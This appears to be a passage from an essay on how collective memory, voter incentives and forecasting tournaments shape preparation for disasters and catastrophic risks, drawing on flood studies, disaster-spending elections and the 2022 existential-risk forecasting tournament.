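| Edition | Most severe over two years | Most severe over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cost-of-living crisis | Failure to mitigate climate change |
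| 2024 | Misinformation and disinformation | Extreme weather |
| 2025 | Misinformation and disinformation | Extreme weather |
| 2026 | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather |

The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact in January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan. A year later it ranked them first. The underlying danger of pandemics had not changed that much in twelve months, so the survey's respondents were mostly reacting to the pandemic they were living through.

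The World Economic Forum also asks which risk is most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year. In its *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), state-based armed conflict rose from eighth place to first, chosen by 23 percent of respondents. Wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan explain some of this rise, but the question had also changed. In the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five risks, and about a quarter chose war between states. In 2025 they had to choose one, and the category now also covered civil wars, coups and terrorism. A respondent whose views had not changed could still have contributed to the rise. In the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), armed conflict fell to 14 percent, and geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and tariffs, took first place with 18 percent.

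Economic risks have moved just as abruptly. In the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking, inflation fell from 7th in 2024 to 29th in 2025, then rose to 21st in 2026. Economic downturn went from 9th to 19th to 11th over the same years. As in polls on the most urgent problem, a risk can fall in rank because others have risen. A few respondents can also move a risk several places. In the 2025 list for the coming year, inequality reached the top ten with 2 percent of the choices, about 18 of some 900 respondents.

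The rankings therefore show the concerns of the people the Forum surveyed, who are not the same each year. They can't show whether a danger has grown or shrunk, or whether anyone has stopped worrying about lower-ranked risks. They are useful here mainly for comparing concerns over two years with concerns over ten. Extreme weather has topped the ten-year list in three consecutive editions, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2026) reports that environmental risks still dominate that list, although they fell in the short-term ranking. The difference is sharper for AI, whose adverse outcomes ranked about 30th over two years and 5th over ten in 2026, though the World Economic Forum announced the results with the words "AI anxiety soars".

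Leaders and experts can evidently keep a distant danger in mind when asked about the next ten years, but their daily work probably follows the two-year list more closely.

### From talk to records

Page views and rankings cover a few years at most, while memory can last for generations. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) uses a model with two kinds of memory. Communicative memory, which people sustain by talking, fades quickly. Some of it passes into cultural memory, which consists of texts, monuments and other records and fades slowly. If people forget communicative memory at a rate p and record it at a rate r, the share that gets recorded is r/(p + r).

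Suppose, for illustration, that talk fades at a rate p of 0.9 a year, the community turns it into records at a rate r of 0.1, and records fade at 0.02. Of 100 initial units of attention, about 8 are left after ten years, nearly all in records. If the community makes records at twice the rate, about 15 are left. It has to do this early, because most of the talk is over within two or three years.

Candia and Uzzi fitted the model to citations of American patents and physics papers. Inventors and physicists forgot faster as the literature grew, whereas Lorenz-Spreen had found scientific papers to be an exception to this pattern. They also became more selective about what they remembered, which slowed the loss. But inventors cite old patents because they are useful, while people who act on the record of a disaster have to give something up.

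### Villages that moved back to the river

Settlement records can show whether people acted on a memory. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic. They chose seven extreme floods of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high the centre of each new settlement stood above the nearest watercourse, then compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in the generations after it.

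In the first generation (25 years) after a flood, founders of settlements chose higher sites. In the second, the average height fell back to roughly what it had been before the flood, and it did not change reliably in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses, and they call the idea that communities hand down knowledge of distant events a myth.

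The pattern is plausible, but two findings give reason for caution. Fanta and colleagues meant to use settlements outside the Vltava basin as a comparison, but those settlements moved uphill even more after the floods. They suggest that many of the same floods struck there too, which would leave the study without an unaffected group. In a smaller set of 252 settlements in mapped valleys, the share founded inside flood zones did not reliably change after the floods.

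The dates for the early centuries are also uncertain. When archaeologists could date a village's founding only to the first half of the fourteenth century, the researchers recorded it as 1325, which is before the flood of 1342 even if the founders arrived after it. Most of the settlements date from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, when the records are better.

Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that people may have remembered the floods and gone back anyway. They needed water every day, whereas an extreme flood came once in several generations. The safer land also filled up as the population grew. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge all this, and it weakens their claim about myth. Their data show that caution lasted about a generation, but not why it ended.

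### The half-life of awareness in Dresden

Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, tried to measure forgetting directly. They built a model of Dresden, on the river Elbe, for the years 1798 to 2013. Awareness (A) is the share of households on the floodplain that know they are at risk. It changes according to

dA/dt = αL(1 − A) − μA

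where L is the loss from flooding, α is how strongly people react to a loss, and μ is the rate of forgetting. Between floods L is zero, so awareness shrinks by the same proportion each year, and its half-life is 0.693/μ. The best estimate of μ was about 0.04 a year, which gives a half-life of 17 years. Preparedness, the share of possible precautions that households have taken, had a half-life of 34.5 years.

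With a half-life of h years, the fraction left after t years is 0.5^(t/h). The half-life is 17 years for flood awareness and 34.5 years for preparedness. After 50 years without a flood, awareness is therefore down to 13 percent of its starting level and preparedness to 37 percent.

The estimate of 17 years may be too long. Earlier studies suggested 7 to 10 years, and Barendrecht and colleagues found in tests on artificial data that their method underestimates forgetting when most observations come from the end of the period, as in Dresden. The table therefore includes the shorter half-lives.

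| Years since the flood | Awareness left (half-life 17) | Awareness left (half-life 10) | Awareness left (half-life 7) | Preparedness left (half-life 34.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | 18% | 8% | 61% |
| 50 | 13% | 3% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 13% |

Whether the figure is 3 or 13 percent, few people would still expect a flood. A bigger problem is that nobody observed most of this decay. The awareness figures come from telephone surveys after the floods of 2002, 2006 and 2013, and the 2006 survey reached only 21 households. Barendrecht and colleagues also assumed from the start that preparedness fades no faster than awareness. The assumption is sensible, because a raised electrical socket still protects a house whose owner has forgotten the flood, but they did not test it against the data.

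Still, Dresden's recent history supports the general picture. The city had no damaging flood from the 1940s until 2002, and by then awareness and preparedness were close to zero. Households then took precautions, and by 2013 they had about 39 percent of the possible measures in place. These helped reduce the damage, and the model's estimate of the loss from the 2013 flood is 112 million euros, compared with 166 million in 2002. But people did not leave the floodplain. Buildings covered 18 percent of it in 1798 and 37 percent in 2014, and floods had almost no effect on this growth.

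### Marks, rituals and rules

Some communities have tried to make the memory of a disaster outlast its witnesses. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* (Kiss, Viglione and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a thousand entries from chronicles, charters and other sources to reconstruct 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343. Four were of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Only one remained in public memory, the Magdalena Flood of July 1342, which devastated the valleys of the Main and the middle Rhine. German towns put up numerous flood marks and plaques for it on well-known buildings, apparently for the first time. Prague put up no marks for the Candlemas Flood of February 1342, although that flood destroyed two-thirds of the city's stone bridge.

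The flood marks may have preserved the memory, but towns may have marked the flood that already impressed them most. Kiss and colleagues also suggest that chroniclers may have exaggerated one famous episode, and that people may have seen the floods that followed as a continuation of it. We can't separate these causes with only one flood that everybody remembered.

In response to the damage from the Candlemas Flood of 1342, the builders of Prague's new bridge, now the Charles Bridge, gave it broader and higher arches and pointed piers that break up ice, and they raised the riverbanks by as much as 9 metres. These changes went on protecting people who had never heard of the flood. For a danger that returns every few centuries, a durable structure may be more reliable than memory, as long as someone pays to maintain it.

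Protection can also speed up forgetting. Once a dyke stops the smaller floods, people lose their reminders of the risk and build more houses behind it, so the rare flood that comes over the top does more damage. Engineers call this the levee effect. A rule against building on a floodplain avoids the extra houses, but it faces similar pressure, because each dry year makes it look less necessary to the people it stops from building.

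Written warnings alone seem to do little. Fanta and colleagues note that chronicles recorded the old floods but did not change where people settled. The Japanese tsunami stones that Yang and Sandberg cite have a mixed record. At Aneyoshi, one stone is inscribed with a warning not to build below it, and the houses above it escaped the 2011 tsunami. But many other communities had built on low ground despite their stones.

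Rituals can work better because they repeat the lesson. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, families told their children in stories and songs about the *smong*, a great wave that killed many people in 1907, and taught them to run to the hills when the sea drew back after a strong earthquake. The tsunami of December 2004 killed seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people. Since hardly anyone alive in 2004 could have remembered 1907, this is strong evidence that people can inherit the memory of a disaster.

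The lesson of the *smong* was also easy to follow because it required nothing until the ground shook. A Czech villager who lived uphill because of an old flood had to carry water up every day. Most protection against catastrophic risks is a continuing burden like the villager's. A stockpile of masks costs money every year, and a government that gives up a weapon must keep doing without it.

Repeated reminders could still help, and Fanta and colleagues suggest that people need one about once in each generation. If a reminder every 25 years restored awareness completely, it would never fall below 36 percent of its peak in a population with Dresden's half-life of 17 years. With a half-life of 7 years it would fall to 8 percent, so reminders would have to be much more frequent. Even these figures are optimistic, because a commemoration is unlikely to restore as much awareness as a real flood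 does.

### Dangers without witnesses

Memory of river floods is a fairly good guide to memory of pandemics, which also recur, kill people in every affected town and leave survivors who can describe them. Memory of floods may even be easier to sustain, because a high-water mark shows where the danger is, and a family can protect itself by moving uphill without waiting for an international agreement.

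Nuclear war is harder to compare with floods. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only people who have experienced a nuclear attack, and in March 2025 their number fell below 100,000, with an average age of 86. If concern about nuclear war followed the flood pattern, it would weaken as they die. However, most of the demonstrators of 1983 had no personal memory of the bombings, and many were born after them. New missiles in Europe and worse relations between the superpowers revived the fear without a new disaster, so later events can partly replace witnesses in keeping people concerned.

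Nobody has lived through an asteroid strike on a city or a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, so there is no memory whose half-life could be calculated. Public concern has to start from argument and evidence, and Wiener's unavailability heuristic suggests that it will start low. But climate scientists warned of harm decades before most people could notice it, and worry about the climate reached its highest recorded levels without any single disaster to start it. That worry grew through repeated assessments, yearly conferences and a movement that recruited people too young to have heard the first warnings.

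## Election results and support for prevention

A society can remember a danger and still do little about it. Most protection against disasters has to come from governments, and elected governments need to keep their voters' support. Prevention makes this hard because it costs money now and voters can't see it succeed. A levee looks like a waste of money if the river never rises, and if the river does rise and the levee holds, few people will think about the damage they escaped. By then another party may be in office. Families whose houses have flooded, by contrast, know which government sent them relief money.

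### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined county records of presidential election results from 1988 to 2004, estimated property and crop damage from natural disasters, and federal spending.

Healy and Malhotra used federal records, which label each payment by programme, to sort disaster spending into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra left a large programme of grants to fire departments out of their main analysis, because most of that money was a response to the attacks of September 2001. Between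 1985 and 2004, natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up the spending in the three years before each election. They then tested whether the president's party did better when spending was higher, after allowing for the damage, the party's previous result in the county and the national swing. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as being on the coast, could not explain the result.

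When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Healy and Malhotra also separated money that went to individuals from money spent on shared projects. The table converts their estimates into the change in the party's vote when each kind of spending rises from $1 to $10 per person.

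| Kind of spending | Change in vote (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Relief spent on shared projects | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| Preparedness spent on shared projects | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.12 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to +1.50 |

Only relief paid to individuals earned votes. Shared relief earned none, even though it included clearing debris, which is quick and easy to see. Voters may therefore be rewarding money they personally receive more than relief itself. We can learn almost nothing from the last row, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

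Healy and Malhotra also checked whether voters overlook projects because a previous president began them, but voters didn't reward projects that started and finished within one term either. Nor did they reward especially large projects.

How much voters reward relief may be somewhat overstated. Counties that had supported the president's party more strongly received more relief, about 1.8 percent more for each extra percentage point of the vote. Healy and Malhotra controlled for the previous vote, but if officials also sent money to places where the party was already gaining ground, some of that gain would be mistaken for a response to relief. Still, Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make it Rain?*, also found that voters respond to what officials do after a disaster, and more strongly than to the damage itself.

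### How $1 became $15

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because preparedness appears to save far more than it costs. They estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, a figure other researchers often repeat.

They first compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. When that spending was 1 percent higher, damage was 0.105 percent lower. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105 percent of it is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1 percent of it is $6.7 million. Dividing the first amount by the second gives $7.37 of damage prevented per dollar in one cycle.

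A levee goes on working after the next election, so they added the savings from later cycles. They reduced these by 4 percent a year, because money today could earn interest, and by another 6 percent a year, because levees wear out. Over four years the two rates come to 17 and 26 percent. The total is

$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1)

or a little over $15.

The statistical margin of error around 0.105 runs from about 0.02 to 0.19, so by the same arithmetic the figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. It is also an average. Governments probably do the most urgent projects first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, so the next dollar would prevent less damage than the last one did. But the calculation counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out any lives saved.

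The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports expert estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness returns $4 to $15. Preparedness would be worth paying for anywhere in that range, but none of these figures measures the return on a particular project.

### Why sensible voters might not reward prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a formal model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. As Hartmann (2023) explains in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, the model assumes that voters don't know how likely a disaster is, and that some politicians are corrupt and profit from prevention spending. A corrupt politician will spend whether or not a project is needed, so spending is a sign of corruption.

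Suppose 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention. The other 80 are honest and spend only when a project is needed, which is one time in ten. Then 20 corrupt politicians and 8 honest ones will spend. A voter who can't tell whether the project is needed should think there is a 71 percent chance (20 in 28) that a politician who spends on it is corrupt. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs may then hold back even when a project is needed, which makes spending an even stronger sign of corruption.

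Corruption is probably the weakest part of this explanation, since politicians can steal relief money too, and the survey evidence doesn't suggest that voters worry much about corruption in prevention in particular. But the model doesn't require much corruption, because waste or incompetence could have a similar effect as long as voters can't tell useful projects from useless ones.

### What people say they want

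Healy and Malhotra's results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. In the group given no extra information, the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. People affected by disasters gave no more to preparedness than others, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by self-reports or by county records of damage and injuries. Households in Dresden took more precautions after the floods, so experience may change what people do at home more than what they want from government.

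Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether information changed people's minds. They told a randomly chosen third of the respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among people who were told nothing. In a second experiment, respondents considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support averaged 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and 68 when it cost $2 million. Both effects were small, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

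Bechtel and Mannino interpret the 48 percent share for preparedness as opposition, while other researchers interpret it as support. Someone with no opinion might well split the money about evenly, so the figure is weak evidence of enthusiasm. But preparedness received only about 6 percent of combined spending on relief and preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's data, and even an indifferent public seems to want much more than that.

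Politicians may underestimate voters' support for preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. On average, people thought their state should spend about six times as much as it did on both preparedness and relief. Legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness.

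The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024). They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Before either idea had come up in the survey, 30 percent of respondents mentioned prevention in their own words and 33 percent mentioned relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention raised the share who would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

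However, the survey defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster". That wording implies that the spending will work, which the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model can't know. Respondents also learned what the governor had spent, which most real voters never do. The surveys therefore show that people like prevention when someone tells them about it and implies that it works. This is compatible with finding no reward for it in real elections.

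Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Legislatures had put eleven of these on general election ballots as referendums. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all legislative referendums in general elections. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, but the results count against the idea that voters reject it.

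Some of these votes followed a disaster. In January 2005, experts warned that flooding in California's Central Valley was a "ticking time bomb". Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and in 2006, 64 percent of Californians voted for a measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control. A disaster's effect on public support may not last. Healy and Malhotra report that 30 percent of New Orleans residents called repairing the levees and pumps one of the top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2 percent named flood protection as the top concern in mid-2008. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller. Gilens and colleagues found that support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, twice as much as support for relief fell, though most people still put prevention first.

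### Evidence from other countries

Hartmann ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. In November 2018, 810 villagers each compared six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. Hartmann randomly varied the descriptions. One candidate might have worked hard on a preparedness plan, while another might have attended meetings to coordinate relief. Each description also included whether the plan had limited the damage and whether the candidate had donated money to the village.

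Villagers rewarded effort on relief more than effort on preparedness, but they valued a plan that had worked about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters want effective prevention but doubt that politicians can deliver it. The finding about successful plans is convincing. The finding about effort is harder to interpret. Villagers already knew from the description whether the plan had worked, so doubt about its results can't easily explain why they gave less credit for effort on preparedness. Hartmann found no sign that concern about corruption explained it either.

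The election studies Hartmann reviews mostly agree with the American results on relief. Voters in India punished governments less for bad weather when relief was effective, and a German study found that gratitude for relief can last several years. In Colombia, only payments to individuals clearly helped mayors. Brazil is a partial exception on prevention. After droughts, Brazilian voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness as well as relief, although the effect of relief was larger and more reliable. Preparedness can therefore win votes, at least soon after a disaster.

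### Three remedies

If voters undervalue prevention because they don't know that it works, informing them could help. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment suggests that facts increase support a little, but they measured the effect immediately after presenting the facts. Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that general facts will not be enough, because a voter can know that prevention is usually worthwhile and still doubt that a particular levee is worth building. Independent audits and projects that people can see for themselves would address that doubt better.

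In the late 1990s, the American programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster prevention and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote in those communities rose by 1.9 points relative to other places. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the communities.

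If politicians misjudge their voters, polls could correct them cheaply. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if prevention spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation. Healy and Malhotra's results partly support him, since presidents who spent more on preparedness did not clearly lose votes. But they gained none, and the same money could have won some if spent on relief. Voters also can't easily check whether spending is wasteful. Correcting politicians' beliefs would remove a mistaken fear of backlash but give them little reason to act.

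If elections are the problem, a body insulated from them could make the decisions, since it wouldn't need to win votes for a levee that nobody notices. However, voters couldn't dismiss it for wasting money, so it would still be hard to tell useful projects from useless ones, and elected politicians would usually still control its budget. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's flood defences. The expected completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Hurricane Katrina.

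The evidence best supports combining visible projects with outside checks on whether they work. Polling politicians is worth doing because it costs little.

### When the benefits go elsewhere

In nearly all these studies, the voters would have benefited from the protection they were judging. But much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to people in other countries and later generations, who have no vote. Because prevention is a public good, each government also has a reason to wait for others to pay.

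Voters sometimes pay to protect strangers. In Los Angeles County, 67 percent voted for California's flood measure, although most of the spending would protect people elsewhere. But those people lived in the same state, and voters had recently seen pictures of the flooding in New Orleans. Climate policy seems harder. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane became more likely to support environmental regulation, and then did worse in the following elections. Those who changed mostly held safe seats, so members in less secure seats may have avoided the risk.

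Voters also can't learn from experience whether a policy against nuclear war or an engineered pandemic works, as they can with more frequent disasters. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95 percent of counties had at least one damaging event in the three years before an election, and Malawian villagers can see nearly every year whether a plan worked. Without many past disasters to compare, nobody can calculate a figure like $15 either. Healy and Malhotra's discount rates would also make long-term prevention look almost worthless. At 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year, a safeguard built today against a danger fifty years away would count for less than one cent on the dollar. Those rates may suit a levee, but for a global catastrophe they would leave most of the harm to later generations uncounted.

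Gilens and colleagues draw a more hopeful comparison with defence spending. Like prevention, it prepares for uncertain threats, protects whole communities and is open to waste, yet the public strongly supports it. But armed forces protect the country that pays for them, usually against an enemy that people can name. A government could make a similar case for pandemic monitoring, which protects its own citizens first. That case would be harder to make for cutting carbon emissions, because most of the people who benefit live in other countries or have not yet been born.

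## Forecasting tournaments, markets and panels

To justify spending on prevention, a government needs some idea of how likely each danger is. There is no long record of nuclear wars or engineered pandemics to calculate from, so researchers have tried to get usable estimates from human judgement. Their main tool is the forecasting tournament, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities.

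### How a tournament works

The organisers write questions that will have a clear answer by a set date, such as whether two named countries will sign a treaty before the end of the year. Each forecaster answers with a probability and can change it whenever there is news. Once the answer is known, the organisers score the forecasts, usually with a rule that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

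Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Some tournaments add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

The rule rewards honesty. If the true probability of the event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect to score

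q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to make p as close to q as possible. Exaggerating a danger to attract attention makes the expected score worse.

Many tournaments score a forecast for every day the question is open, which rewards people for following the news. If the event happens, someone who said 70 percent for the first half of the period and 90 percent for the second gets an average Brier score of 0.05, while someone who stayed at 70 gets 0.09 (lower is better). The organisers then combine the forecasts, most simply by taking the median. They can also give more weight to people who have been accurate before, or move the combined forecast further from 50 percent, which helps when each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious.

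### What the early tournaments established

The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid several teams to compete at forecasting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. Its leaders, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, found that some volunteers were accurate year after year, and they called the top 2 percent superforecasters.

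Yang and Sandberg report that tournament methods consistently produce better short- and medium-term forecasts than individual experts do. The organisers weight and combine many estimates, put the best performers into teams, and train people to correct common biases. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the think tank fp21, finds that some new methods have outperformed highly trained intelligence analysts, but warns that much of the research is immature.

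This forecasting record mostly covers questions that were answered within two years. Accuracy seems to fall as the horizon lengthens, and expertise doesn't always help. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note that in Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell fastest among people with one big theory who were forecasting five years ahead in their own field. Tetlock's explanation was that they felt free to follow the theory because they didn't expect their forecasts to be checked soon. People forecasting the rest of the century can't expect to learn whether they were right.

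### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, extended forecasting tournaments to long-term catastrophic risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or general catastrophic risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote an overview of the AI results with the institute, reverses these two figures. But her table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, which is more than the 80 that the reversed figures would allow.

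The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team considered another team's arguments. The most important questions will have no answers for decades, so the institute offered participants money for accuracy on questions with early answers, for arguments that persuaded others, and for correctly predicting other people's forecasts.

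The questions defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gives 9 percent and 1 percent. The table shows how the superforecasters divided the risk by cause, according to Hadshar.

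| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI the most likely cause of extinction. They and the experts disagreed most about AI. The AI experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Similarly, people who worried more about Covid-19 tended to worry more about the climate.

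The smallest of these numbers deserve little trust. The five causes add up to 0.47 percent for extinction, less than half the superforecasters' overall figure. Medians of separate questions need not add up to the overall median, and people may have had other causes in mind, but the format of the answer also matters. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

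About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives much attention to human extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 20 percent figure therefore reflects the views of experts willing to spend months on such a project, and other specialists in the same fields may be less worried.

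The two groups disagreed about how likely disaster is, but they had similar priorities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. A government could have used these answers to decide where to send its next grant without settling which group was right about the probabilities.

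### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants had four months of discussion and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but the two groups ended about as far apart as they began. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially. They suggest that participants looked to confirm what they already thought because they were in little danger of being proved wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, someone who sincerely believed that only much more powerful systems would be dangerous would make the same forecasts.

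Some participants blamed the format. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread over too many questions, and he could not get colleagues who dismissed recent progress as hype to look closely at his reasons. Others, commenting on the institute's announcement, described waiting a week or more for replies from anonymous teammates. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics.

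The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better engagement would bring estimates closer by gathering 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thinks they understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates hardly converged, so poor discussion is unlikely to be the main explanation for the 2022 result.

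Both sides gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or a comparably terrible outcome from AI at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger will come. The timing affects how urgently a government should act, but on either view it has reason to keep watching the risk for a very long time.

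### The check in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts on these questions with the outcomes and found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely forecasters' scores were spread) ahead of the least accurate, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the educated public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place them below about 97 percent of participants.

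The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. That is a large gain for very little effort, but individuals were a fairly weak benchmark. They failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, and even the median failed to beat a rule that extended the existing trend. Such rules do well over two or three years, when most rare events don't happen and most quantities move slowly, but they don't help forecast an event that has no trend to extend.

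Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
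| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. A general expectation that things change slowly would produce this pattern, and it would also produce low estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

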